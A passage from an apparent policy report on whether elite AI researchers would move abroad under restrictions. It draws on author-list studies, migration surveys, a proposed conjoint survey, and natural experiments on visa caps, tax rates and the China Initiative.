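In the update, 70% of the authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. Thirteen authors had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also returned. Time spent in the United States did not predict whether a person remained there.

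Of the 49 people in the first study with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. Nineteen had started in China, gone abroad and come back, and 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China. Only seven had moved from China to the United States and stayed. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025) concludes from such figures that policymakers must compete harder to attract and keep talent.

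DeepSeek's author lists are poor evidence of how often Chinese researchers trained in America return home. Everyone in the study had written a paper for DeepSeek, so a Chinese researcher who trained at Stanford and then spent ten years at Google had almost no chance of being included. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay, 100 go home, and 20 of those who return join one laboratory in Hangzhou. An analyst who studies only that laboratory will find that all 20 of its American-trained staff went home, although the true rate of return is 10%. Studying only the Chinese staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices would produce the opposite error, a return rate of zero. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided both errors by starting with people who were in the United States in 2019, before anyone knew which of them would leave.

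The finding about length of stay has the same weakness and is based on 13 people. The much larger dataset from Shvadron and colleagues suggests that people do become less likely to leave, but only after about ten years. About 10% of graduates leave America in the first five years, and about 11% of those who remain leave in the next five. Of those still there after ten years, only about 6% leave in the following five. These percentages are rounded, but they fit the expectation that people with houses and children move less.

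The DeepSeek data probably also contain mistakes about who the authors are. The career histories come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that uses software to match papers to people. According to Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek's authors have had affiliations with Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. OpenAlex probably confused them with other people who have the same names, although some AI engineers do have unusual pasts. The study also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the career he is known to have built in Hangzhou.

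Shvadron and colleagues built their own matching system because they found many errors in OpenAlex's. When they paired dissertations with papers by name alone, only about 6% of the pairs with East Asian names were correct.

Mix-ups like these make researchers seem to have moved and been cited more than they have. If a single paper by a namesake in Texas were credited to a researcher in Hangzhou, the data would wrongly show that researcher spending one year in the US, which is the most common length of stay recorded. The true share of authors who never left China is therefore probably higher than 54%. The Hoover Institution describes the 80 authors with US affiliations as the most accomplished in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations, but some of those citations may belong to other people.

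The finding that most of DeepSeek's authors trained entirely in China holds despite these objections, and the errors probably make the share look smaller than it is. It means that strong laboratories could continue elsewhere after a ban in the United States, even if no researchers left the country. But a country that can staff a laboratory like DeepSeek mostly from its own universities also gains less from each researcher who arrives.

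### The people who build frontier models

Studies of conference authors can help predict research flight only if those authors resemble the staff of frontier laboratories. The laboratories do not publish career data on their staff, so the evidence comes from leaked lists and the credits on technical papers.

When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants who had studied abroad, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. A leaked list of 44 team members, supposedly from an anonymous Meta employee, appeared on X the following month. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reports that half of those listed came from China, three quarters were first-generation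 immigrants, and three quarters had doctorates.

On these measures, Meta's team looks much like the conference authors. About two thirds of elite researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad, and about 42% earned it in China. A list of 44 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if Meta had picked them at random, so the difference between Meta's 50% and the 42% could be due to chance.

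The Chinese-trained share of OpenAI's GPT-5 credits is lower, at only 15%, and staff who aren't researchers probably don't account for the whole gap. DeepSeek's V3 report lists its 197 authors by role, and about a quarter of them worked at least partly in data annotation, business or compliance. If a quarter of the people in the GPT-5 credits had similar roles, and none of them had Chinese degrees, the Chinese-trained share among the rest would still be only 20%.

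Publication records also differ widely within a laboratory. Zegart and Johnston looked at 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They had a mean of about 4,400 citations but a median of only 338. The median number of publications was 16. A few are famous scientists, while most have the record of a promising young academic. Many would probably qualify as elite under the NeurIPS definition, which would also include thousands of people who have never worked on a frontier model.

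The DeepSeek papers also give a rough idea of how many people make a team. Thirty-one people were authors of all five papers in the first study. A year later, with two more papers and 133 more authors, 31 people had still worked on every paper. The R1 paper named 18 of its 194 contributors as core. This suggests that a few dozen experienced people might be enough to carry a laboratory's methods from one model to the next. But someone can appear on every paper without being essential, and these people also had a large staff, a supply of chips and a wealthy parent company.

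Meta's list shows that elite AI researchers will change employers quickly. About 40% of the 44 came from OpenAI, and NDTV reports that 20% came from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, a data company. The person who posted the list guessed that each was earning $10 million to $100 million a year. Colleagues who would leave OpenAI for Meta for that pay might also leave for Abu Dhabi or Beijing, but moving to another company in California is much easier for a family than moving to another continent.

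### Researchers who went back to China

In 2026, newspapers reported on many AI researchers who had returned to China. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes their growing number, and people who discuss the subject often mention three names.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's study. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Yang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, in only four years. Apple wanted to hire him, and Stanford and MIT had research posts open to him. His supervisor recalled that Yang expected to regret it for life if he never tried to start a company. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to China to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot, but The Straits Times reports that he returned after his doctorate. If the earlier date is right, he left the US well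 before ChatGPT set off the AI boom.

Yao Shunyu was a leading researcher at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI model research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Yao's move from a frontier laboratory to a Chinese competitor is closer to research flight than Yang's, although OpenAI was free to continue its work. A job at a Chinese company also doesn't necessarily require moving to China. KrASIA notes that ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle and recruits at American conferences.

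A second AI researcher named Yao Shunyu, not the one at Tencent, left Anthropic in 2025, partly because its executives had publicly called China a security threat, and went to Google. Metz and Tan quote Yao as saying "I don't think there is a way for me to stay", referring to Anthropic. Yao had a strong reason to leave Anthropic but could move to another American employer. A researcher would not have that option if a ban applied to every laboratory in the country.

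Most of the returnees in the news work in sciences other than AI. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a neurobiologist, a specialist in black holes and a Nobel-winning chemist. The AI scientists are Ling Haibin, a professor who created a plant identification app, and Liang Jie, who works on computer vision, and neither came from a frontier laboratory. The newspaper picked the stories its readers had liked best from dozens of departures. The reasons it gives, a shortage of funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects, have little to do with restrictions on research.

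Stories like these cannot show that departures are increasing, because even the normal rate would produce many such stories. Carnegie traced roughly 1,480 researchers with Chinese first degrees to the United States in 2025, which suggests a total near 3,700 once the untraced authors are included. If 1.7% of them go to China each year, that is about 60 people, or more than one a week.

Even a low rate of departure can matter, because the rate counts a laboratory's founder and its newest intern equally. If 20 of the 100 researchers in the 2019 group could have led a frontier laboratory, and each had a 10% chance of going to China, the chance that at least one of them went would be 88%. A country with enough such people is almost certain to lose someone who can build a serious rival, even if 90% of them stay.

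The returnees may also be more likely to start companies. Two of the ten who went to China did so, compared with three of the 87 who stayed in America. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck, but American immigration rules are a plausible explanation. CSET found that fewer than 20% of international graduates in the private sector worked at small companies, compared with more than 40% of Americans, and attributed the gap to immigration rules that make startups hard to found or join. Someone determined to start a company therefore has an extra reason to do it at home.

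Moonshot shows how much can follow from one departure. It has raised more than a billion dollars, and rankings in July 2026 placed its Kimi K3 model alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Yang returned to a country that already had investors and thousands of well-trained engineers. In a country without them, Yang would have had to bring most of a team. It is also hard to know how much China would have lost if Yang had taken the job at Apple, since DeepSeek reached the frontier with staff who had mostly never worked or studied abroad.

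## Surveys of where AI researchers say they would move

Career records show where researchers moved, but not who else was willing to move. Two teams surveyed AI researchers in late 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Both found that the United States was by far the most popular destination, and that few researchers from outside China expected to move to China. Researchers working in the United States estimated a higher chance of leaving than career records suggest. Neither team asked researchers what they would do if a government banned their work.

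### The survey of conference authors

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey that ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. The team emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. One in ten respondents who completed it won a $250 gift card.

The main question asked respondents to which countries they might move within three years to work or study, counting only those where they put the chance above 25%. They could tick several countries from a list that left out the one where they lived, write in another, or choose "none of these". Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, give the numbers behind the percentages:

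| Country | Respondents living there | Others who might move there | As a share of non-residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 134 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 133 | 35% |
| Canada | 22 | 114 | 28% |
| Switzerland | 22 | 105 | 25% |
| France | 25 | 66 | 16% |
| China | 21 | 41 | 10% |
| Singapore | 3 | 34 | 8% |

Almost as many respondents chose Britain as chose the United States. The American percentage is higher because it excludes the many respondents who already lived there and so could not choose it. If the United States banned frontier work, its appeal to researchers elsewhere would matter less than the appeal of Britain, Canada and China to researchers already in the United States.

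About half of the respondents with a first degree from China would consider moving there, compared with around 5% of the rest. This fits the conference counts, in which nearly all of China's elite researchers took their first degree there. The United States appealed to respondents from everywhere. Scientific strength alone may not change this pattern quickly. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, in which more than 60% expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

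The 25% threshold makes it hard to estimate how many people would move. Someone with a 26% chance of moving to the United States and someone almost certain to move there would have given the same answer. Even if everyone judged their own chances perfectly, the 58% figure would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 68% of non-residents moving there within three years.

Among respondents already living in the United States, 37% ticked "none of these", a higher share than in any other common country of residence. The other 63% gave at least one country a chance above 25%, so if their estimates were accurate, at least 16% of the whole group should have left within three years. In the Carnegie Endowment study of 100 Chinese-origin authors, 13 left in six years, or about 7% in three. The comparison is rough because the survey covered all nationalities, Europeans leave more often, and the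 pandemic closed borders a few months after people answered. Still, the respondents probably overestimated how likely they were to leave.

### Reasons for moving

The team also asked what respondents would consider when thinking about a move abroad, and let them tick as many factors as they liked:

| Factor | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
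| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family and other personal relations there | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

Respondents in Asia were less likely than those in Europe or North America to select personal relations (36% compared with about 64%) or political climate (41% compared with about 66%).

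The percentages show how many people care about each factor, not how much, so the 91% alone doesn't show that researchers would leave if a ban removed professional opportunities at home. A researcher who ticked both opportunities and personal relations might leave for a better laboratory, or might turn down any offer in order to stay near an elderly parent. Predicting what people would do after a ban requires knowing how they would trade one factor against the other.

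In the United States, 69% of respondents called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to high-quality AI research in the country, compared with 44% in Britain, 29% in Canada and 16% in China. The question was about foreign researchers and students in general, so a US citizen who had lost a good student to a visa refusal could reasonably have said yes. Among respondents in the United States whose first degree was from another country, 40% said their own immigration difficulties would influence a decision to move.

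The country with the most complaints about visas was also the one where most people planned to stay. Perhaps researchers complain more about visas in places where more foreigners want to work. Zwetsloot and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers in other countries may see less of a problem because demand for AI talent is lower there.

### The survey of American AI doctorates

*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), a CSET paper, surveyed people with recent AI doctorates from 20 top-ranked US programmes. CSET invited 2,325 people between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 (11%) responded. Of these respondents, 58% were US citizens, 211 worked in the United States and 43 elsewhere.

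This team asked respondents for a probability between 0 and 100%, which is much more informative than asking them to tick a box. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance of moving to another country within three years and a 44% chance of ever doing so. Those outside the United States gave an average of 42% over three years. Excluding them leaves an average of about 20% for those working in the United States.

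The chance of leaving that respondents gave is about three times the rate at which such people have left, or more. Shvadron and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of people who wrote AI dissertations at US universities left within 15 years, or only 4% to 7% every three years. Their method would have missed a one-year post abroad, which a respondent might have had in mind.

By contrast, the share of new Chinese graduates who planned to leave was close to the share of such graduates who left. Someone about to graduate has usually applied for jobs and knows which country those jobs are in. Someone with a secure job who puts the chance of moving abroad at 20% may only mean that moving sounds possible.

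The reasons people gave for their past choices are probably more reliable. Location, research interests and interesting technical problems often influenced those who stayed in the United States, while those who left put more weight on family and friends. When the team asked the 43 people abroad to explain in their own words why they had left, half mentioned family, 35% appealing research elsewhere and 23% immigration trouble. Some gave more than one reason.

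Among respondents working in the United States, 54% called location extremely important in a future job, as did 64% of the US citizens among them. A ban would take away interesting problems to work on without changing where the jobs are. Some people left the United States to be near their families, a reason that had little to do with which research was legal there.

Some of what first drew these people to American doctoral programs would also remain under a ban. CSET found in a companion report that 82% had chosen an American doctorate for the quality of the education, while 48% had done so for future job opportunities.

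Of the 69 non-citizens in the United States who answered questions about their status, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system. Of the 24 non-citizens working in other countries, 12% (about three people) reported significant difficulties with the system where they lived. Among those with difficulties in the United States, 44% had trouble over a visa for a spouse or another relative, and more than three quarters said their difficulties made them more likely to leave. Yet 74% of the temporary residents planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship.

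Respondents to this survey also showed little interest in moving to China, with 86% saying they were "not at all likely" to do so. Of the 21 born in China, 15 saw some likelihood of returning at some point, which is much weaker than planning to return.

### The people who did not answer

More than four fifths of the people each team contacted did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the percentages could be badly wrong. For example, if the 83% who did not answer the conference survey were half as interested in moving to the United States as those who answered, the share interested would be 34% instead of 58%.

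The conference team looked up the careers of 446 people who had not replied and found them similar to the respondents in most respects. The respondents were somewhat more likely to work in universities and had slightly lower h-indexes, a measure that combines how much a scientist publishes with how often others cite the work. But public profiles do not show people's opinions of countries, and Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that people who disliked the United States or Britain may have been less willing to answer a survey from universities there.

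Both surveys overrepresent academics, which matters most for predicting whether researchers would move to continue restricted work, because a ban on frontier work would mainly affect industrial laboratories. In the conference survey, 360 respondents worked only in academia and 109 only in industry. In the doctoral survey, 54% worked in academia, whereas an earlier CSET study of career histories put the share among recent graduates of similar programmes at 34%.

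Both surveys also provide very little information about researchers in China. Only 21 of the conference respondents lived there, under 5% of those whose location the team knew, although China employed about 11% of elite researchers in 2019. The 16% of them who complained about visas were three or four people. China's share of elite researchers has since risen to 41%, so the survey is even less representative of the field today.

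### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled or froze thousands of research grants and revoked the visas of many foreign students. Several organisations then asked scientists whether they would leave the United States. *Nature* polled its readers (reported in Eos, an earth science magazine). *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories. *Surveys on International Talent Pipelines* (Institute for Progress and NAFSA, 2025) covered foreign graduate students and postdocs in many subjects.

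| Survey | Dates | Answers | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* poll | March 2025 | about 1,600 | none, since readers chose to take part | 75% were considering leaving |
| Azoulay and colleagues | March 2025 | 916 | 7% to 8% | share likely to stay fell from 93% to 72% |
| Institute for Progress and NAFSA | August to September 2025 | 1,039 | unknown, since scientific societies passed it on | 64% would definitely or probably try to stay |

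None of these surveys was about AI researchers. The closest group is the 70 people in computer and information sciences among the 1,039.

The *Nature* poll and the biomedical survey took place in the same month but had very different results. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reports that *Nature* found its respondents through its own website, where angry or frightened readers had the most reason to take part. The poll also counted people who were only "considering" a move. For the biomedical survey, Azoulay and colleagues started from a list of 13,240 people they had compiled for a study of laboratory management, so nobody was on it because of a grievance.

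Respondents reported how likely they were to stay in the United States and how likely they had been six months earlier. They might have remembered their earlier views as too rosy, but 262 of them had answered a related question, about satisfaction with their doctorate, before the end of 2024. Their recollections showed no sign of bias, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). Sadun acknowledged in the same article that people do not always follow through on their intentions.

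In surveys of Chinese scientists, intending to leave is easily mistaken for leaving. ICAS, a think tank that studies US-China relations, cites a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent in which 61% had considered leaving. It also contrasts Chinese science and engineering students, who were roughly split between planning to stay and planning to go home, with an 87% stay rate a decade earlier. Part of that apparent drop could come from comparing students' plans with what graduates actually did.

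Records of actual moves are starting to appear. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) uses an annual American Institute of Physics survey of where new physics PhDs live the winter after graduating. If a graduate doesn't reply, the institute asks their supervisor. The share living abroad rose from 16% to 29% in one year among non-citizens, and from about 5% to almost 12% in two years among US citizens.

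| | Fall in share likely to stay (biomedical survey) | Rise in share who left (physics doctorates) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 16 points | about 7 points |
| Non-citizens | 31 points | 13 points |

In both groups, departures rose by a little over two fifths as much as intentions to stay fell. The matching ratios are probably a coincidence, because the groups differ in field and career stage, and someone who is no longer "likely" to stay may be undecided. But the comparison suggests that a sudden fall in intentions to stay is a sign that more people will leave, even if it exaggerates how many.

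When conditions changed sharply, departures roughly doubled among new physics doctorates, both citizens and foreigners, so the low departure rates of earlier years may not be a reliable guide. Moving is easiest at that career stage, however, and nobody has comparable figures for senior AI researchers. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that there is no way to quantify the overall change across American science.

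Another survey, by the health news site STAT, asked about actual departures instead of plans to move. Of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, 13% said their laboratories had lost people to other countries, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026). The share of individuals who left could be much smaller, since a laboratory can have a dozen members.

### How much a hypothetical question can reveal

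The Institute for Progress and NAFSA, an association of international educators, came closest to asking whether researchers would move to continue restricted research. They asked foreign students whether they would try to stay in the United States under current rules, then whether they would if the government abolished Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the country on their student visas. Of the doctoral students who had planned to stay, 49% said they would probably or definitely not try to if the program ended.

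Answers to hypothetical questions can vary widely with how the question is asked and who answers it. The same organisations asked current students whether they would have enrolled without this right to work, and 64% of doctoral students who planned to stay said no. They also asked people who were still choosing where to study. Among those likely to start an American doctorate, only 5 of 64 (8%) said they would not enroll if the right disappeared.

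Part of this gap must come from differences between the groups, since people who want to stay in America care more about working there. But current students give up nothing by saying they would never have come, and they may hope their answer will discourage a rule that would hurt them. Researchers facing a ban on their own work would have the same incentive to threaten to leave.

### A question that would test research flight

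A useful survey would have to describe the ban, the permitted job at home and the foreign offer, because each affects the decision. It could ask staff at frontier laboratories something like this:

> Suppose your government bans the kind of AI research you do now for at least five years, including remote work for foreign employers. Your employer offers you permitted work at your current salary. A laboratory in [country], where your current research is legal, offers you a job at [the same, twice or four times] your salary, with [half as much or as much] computing power as you have now. Your family can get visas and work permits. [None or five] of your closest colleagues have accepted similar offers.
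>
> Two years from now, what is the chance that you will be doing each of the following? Your answers should add up to 100%.
>
> - Your current kind of research in [country]
> - Your current kind of research in another foreign country
> - Other AI work in your present country
> - Work outside AI, or no work, in your present country
> - Something else abroad

The survey would vary the details in brackets at random. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended this method, called a conjoint experiment, for later research on migration. Comparing the answers would show how much extra pay would make up for a weaker laboratory, and whether people are more willing to move when their colleagues do.

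Half the respondents should see the same foreign offer but with no ban, and with continuing their current research at home as an extra answer. Their responses would show how many people would have accepted the offer anyway. The survey should also include a question about whether respondents would return to their old research if the ban ended. This would help identify people who object to the work, though surveys about what work researchers would decline cover this group more directly.

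Suppose a frontier laboratory has 1,000 researchers who, on average, put their chance of doing their current work abroad at 5% without a ban and 20% with one. The ban would appear to add 15 percentage points, or 150 people. If the researchers exaggerate about as much as the comparison between biomedical researchers' intentions and physicists' departures suggests, the real number would be around 60. That might be enough to rebuild a team if they all went to one place, but probably not if they scattered across five countries.

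Two years after the survey, the team could contact the group that was not asked about a ban and compare their predictions with where they live. This would help correct for exaggeration, although people might misjudge their response to a ban by a different amount. The team would also need several hundred respondents from frontier laboratories, because splitting a group of 109, the number of industry-only respondents in 2019, would leave a margin of error of roughly ten points. Stem cell scientists who worked under the 2001 US funding limits have answered survey questions about a real restriction rather than an imagined one.

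## What happened when governments changed visa, tax and exit rules

Economists have measured how skilled people and their employers responded when governments changed the rules on who may enter, work or leave. When the United States limited skilled visas, companies hired more people abroad. When its relations with China worsened, fewer Chinese students came to American universities. Scientists already in the United States mostly stayed, though many changed how they worked. None of the rules banned the research itself.

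### How a natural experiment isolates the effect of a rule

Suppose a government tightens visa rules for engineers but not for economists. The share of foreign engineers who leave each year then rises from 4% to 7%, and the share of foreign economists from 3% to 5%. Because the economists' rate rose two points without the new rule, other causes, such as a recession, probably account for about two points of the engineers' increase, and the rule for the other point.

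Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so analysts check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. A visa lottery gives stronger evidence because chance decides who gets a visa, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike on average.

### Visa limits and hiring abroad

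The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign graduates for three years, renewable once. Congress caps the number of new visas for private companies, and in 2004 the cap fell from 195,000 a year to 65,000. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) combines visa records with confidential government data on 2,263 US multinationals to find out whether companies that could not bring workers to the US would hire them abroad.

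Glennon sorted the companies by how many H-1B workers they had requested in 2001, relative to their US workforce. The cap was too high to matter that year, so the requests reflect how many workers each company wanted. Before 2004, foreign employment followed parallel trends at the heaviest users and at companies that had requested no H-1B workers. After the cap was cut, the heaviest users increased their foreign workforce by 27% more than the companies that had requested none. They were also 6% more likely to start research in a country where they had done none before.

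In April 2007 and April 2008, employers filed so many H-1B visa applications within days that the US government chose among them by lottery. A shortage of visas equal to 1% of a company's US staff raised the growth rate of its foreign workforce by 12% to 16%. Glennon estimates that companies created about 0.3 jobs abroad for every H-1B post they could not fill. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out offices in new countries and the response of foreign companies.

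The two methods have different weaknesses but both support the finding, so it is fairly secure for the companies Glennon studied. Most of the response came from the companies that used visas most heavily, and growth was greatest in Canada, India and China. But the data count jobs rather than track people, so they don't show whether a company that lost the lottery hired the same applicant in Vancouver or someone else in Bangalore.

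The study covers all skilled occupations. Computing jobs made up 69% of H-1B applications in 2017, but few of those workers would count as elite AI researchers. The work stayed legal in the United States, and companies moved some of it because they could not bring in staff. Under a ban on frontier research, companies would have a stronger reason to move the work, but a government enforcing the ban would also try to stop them.

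### Tax rates and star inventors

Patent records show where inventors live, so researchers can use them to follow inventors across borders. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, studied how top tax rates affect where "superstar" inventors live in eight rich countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. They defined superstars as the top 1% of inventors, ranked by the number and value of their patents.

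A country that cuts its top tax rate may also be improving its universities or its economy. To isolate the effect of taxes, Akcigit and colleagues compared inventors of different quality in the same country. A top tax rate matters most to people with the highest incomes, so superstars should respond to a change more than somewhat less successful inventors.

The results are elasticities, the percentage change in the number of inventors when the share of income they keep rises by 1%. The elasticity was about 1 for foreign superstar inventors and 0.03 for domestic ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 of each and cuts its top tax rate from 50% to 45%. Superstars would keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a rise of 10%. The country would gain about 100 foreign superstars and retain about three more domestic ones.

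About two thirds of elite AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, so if AI researchers behave like these inventors, the country depends unusually heavily on people who respond to incentives. The comparison is loose, because many of those researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents. The result is also an unreliable guide to the effect of very large pay offers. A 10% rise in take-home pay is small by the standards of recent competition for AI staff, and the effect of a fivefold rise might be far from proportional.

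Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinationals were more likely to take advantage of tax differences. Inventors were less sensitive to a country's tax rate when their company did more of its research there. Staff at a frontier laboratory's main research site are probably less likely to leave for the same reason, but a ban would end the projects that keep them there.

### The China Initiative

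In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics alleged that they had failed to disclose ties with Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged about two dozen. Gang Chen, an MIT professor, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

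Xie and colleagues searched a catalogue of scientific papers for authors with common Chinese surnames. They counted someone as having left the US for China if the person's first paper gave a US address and later papers gave only Chinese ones. The catalogue does not separate AI researchers from others in engineering and computer science. In that combined group, they counted 77 departures in 2010, 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021.

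Departures rose by half in the three years after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising quickly. The table compares the actual numbers with two projections based on 2010 to 2018, one that adds the same number of people each year and one that adds the same percentage.

| Departures to China, engineering and computer science | Actual | Same yearly increase | Same percentage growth |
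|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 202 | 211 | 220 |
| 2020 | 244 | 226 | 248 |
| 2021 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
| Total | 744 | 678 | 746 |

The three-year total is either 66 people above the earlier trend or almost exactly on it, depending on the projection. These figures could understate the effect, because a scientist's first paper from China may appear a year or more after the move, and because the pandemic made travel difficult in 2020 and 2021. In 2021, the year least affected by the publication delay, departures were above both projections, by 57 and 20 people.

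The published version of the study shows a larger change. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began. This version counts moves to any country, in all fields. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China and Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7% a year before the Initiative and about 20% a year after it.

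Neither version compares Chinese scientists with other foreign scientists, so the study is weaker than a difference-in-differences study. Chinese universities also offered more money and better jobs in those years, and anti-Asian hostility in America rose during the pandemic. The Initiative probably led some people to leave, but the size of its effect is uncertain and may have been small for computer scientists.

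Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision and learning centre at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now runs an AI institute at Peking University. More recently, for CNN, McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 US-based scientists who had joined Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) adds more than a dozen prominent departures this year. These lists probably include only a small share of the people who leave, since Xie and colleagues counted almost 1,500 moves to China in 2021 alone.

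### Students who chose other countries

The best evidence on new arrivals comes from Flynn, Glennon and colleagues' *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). They used public CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their career histories, to identify 129,223 people who started science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. They compared students with ethnically Chinese names to all other students, before and after US-China relations began to worsen in 2016.

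After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university. Since 24% of all students in the sample chose one, that is a fall of about 15%. Among students from the most prestigious universities, the fall was 5.7 points. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which supports the comparison.

Most of the students who avoided America went to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 points. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the share who enrolled in China. When one country becomes less attractive, people may choose the most similar alternative rather than that country's main rival. But the countries most similar to America have far fewer laboratories suitable for frontier AI researchers.

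The decline began two years before the China Initiative and also affected ethnically Chinese students from other countries, whom the US government had little reason to target. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students were reacting mostly to a sense of hostility. A government could therefore lose researchers without changing any rule, and a badly explained restriction on AI could drive away people it did not cover.

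In May 2020 a White House proclamation suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. It exempts undergraduates. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* notes that the proclamation's key terms are unclear, so its reach depends on how officials interpret them. CSET estimated that the suspension could block about a fifth of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

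The fall in sensitive fields may have been much larger than the average for science. *The Uneven Decline of Students from China in U.S. Higher Education* (Chang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used the visa records of about six million foreign students from 2003 to 2021. The researchers classified subjects as sensitive by comparing course descriptions with a State Department list of critical technologies. They found that the number of Chinese doctoral students in sensitive fields fell by about 40%. The records end during the pandemic, when travel from China was especially hard, so the proclamation may have caused only part of the fall.

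### New arrivals and settled researchers

None of these studies looks at AI researchers separately, and they differ in how good their comparison groups are:

| Change | People or jobs in the data | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Visa cap cut, 2004 | Foreign staff of US multinationals, all occupations | Companies that had requested no visas |
| Changes in top tax rates | Star inventors in eight countries | Less successful inventors |
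| China Initiative, 2018 | Scientists with Chinese surnames who first published in the US | None |
| US-China tension from 2016 | Science and engineering students and graduates with Chinese names | Those with other names |
| US-China tension from 2018 | Chinese students, by field | Students from other countries |

Flynn and colleagues used the same method to study who enters the United States and who stays. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate, while ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became only 4% less likely to take their first job in the country. Together, these changes would reduce the number of new Chinese researchers who settle in the United States by about 18%, mostly because fewer would arrive.

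In percentage points, though, the two effects are almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.6. The percentage changes differ because 24% of the doctoral students in the sample chose America, while 85% of American graduates stayed. A fall of 3.6 points is small compared with 85%, but it raised the chance of leaving by about a quarter, from roughly 15% to 18%. So the claim that rules mainly affect new arrivals is true of the number of researchers a country ends up with, but new graduates also respond to the rules.

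Researchers with established careers seem to respond less. In the Carnegie Endowment study, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers were still at US institutions six years later, a period that included most of the China Initiative. One obvious reason is that permanent residents can ignore most changes to the visa system, while a student abroad needs a new visa. The inventor study fits this pattern only partly, because it separates foreigners from citizens but does not report how long the foreigners had lived in the country.

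Many settled scientists changed their work rather than moving abroad. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 45% of Chinese-origin academics who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of those academics feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms. Professional associations distributed the survey, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened scientists were more likely to answer it. But Flynn and colleagues, using publication records, found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive after 2016 and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

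The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began its own investigations of scientists' foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* includes interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had worked or planned to work with colleagues in China. The interviewees were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost their funding for several years. Chang and colleagues list job losses among the consequences of the investigations.

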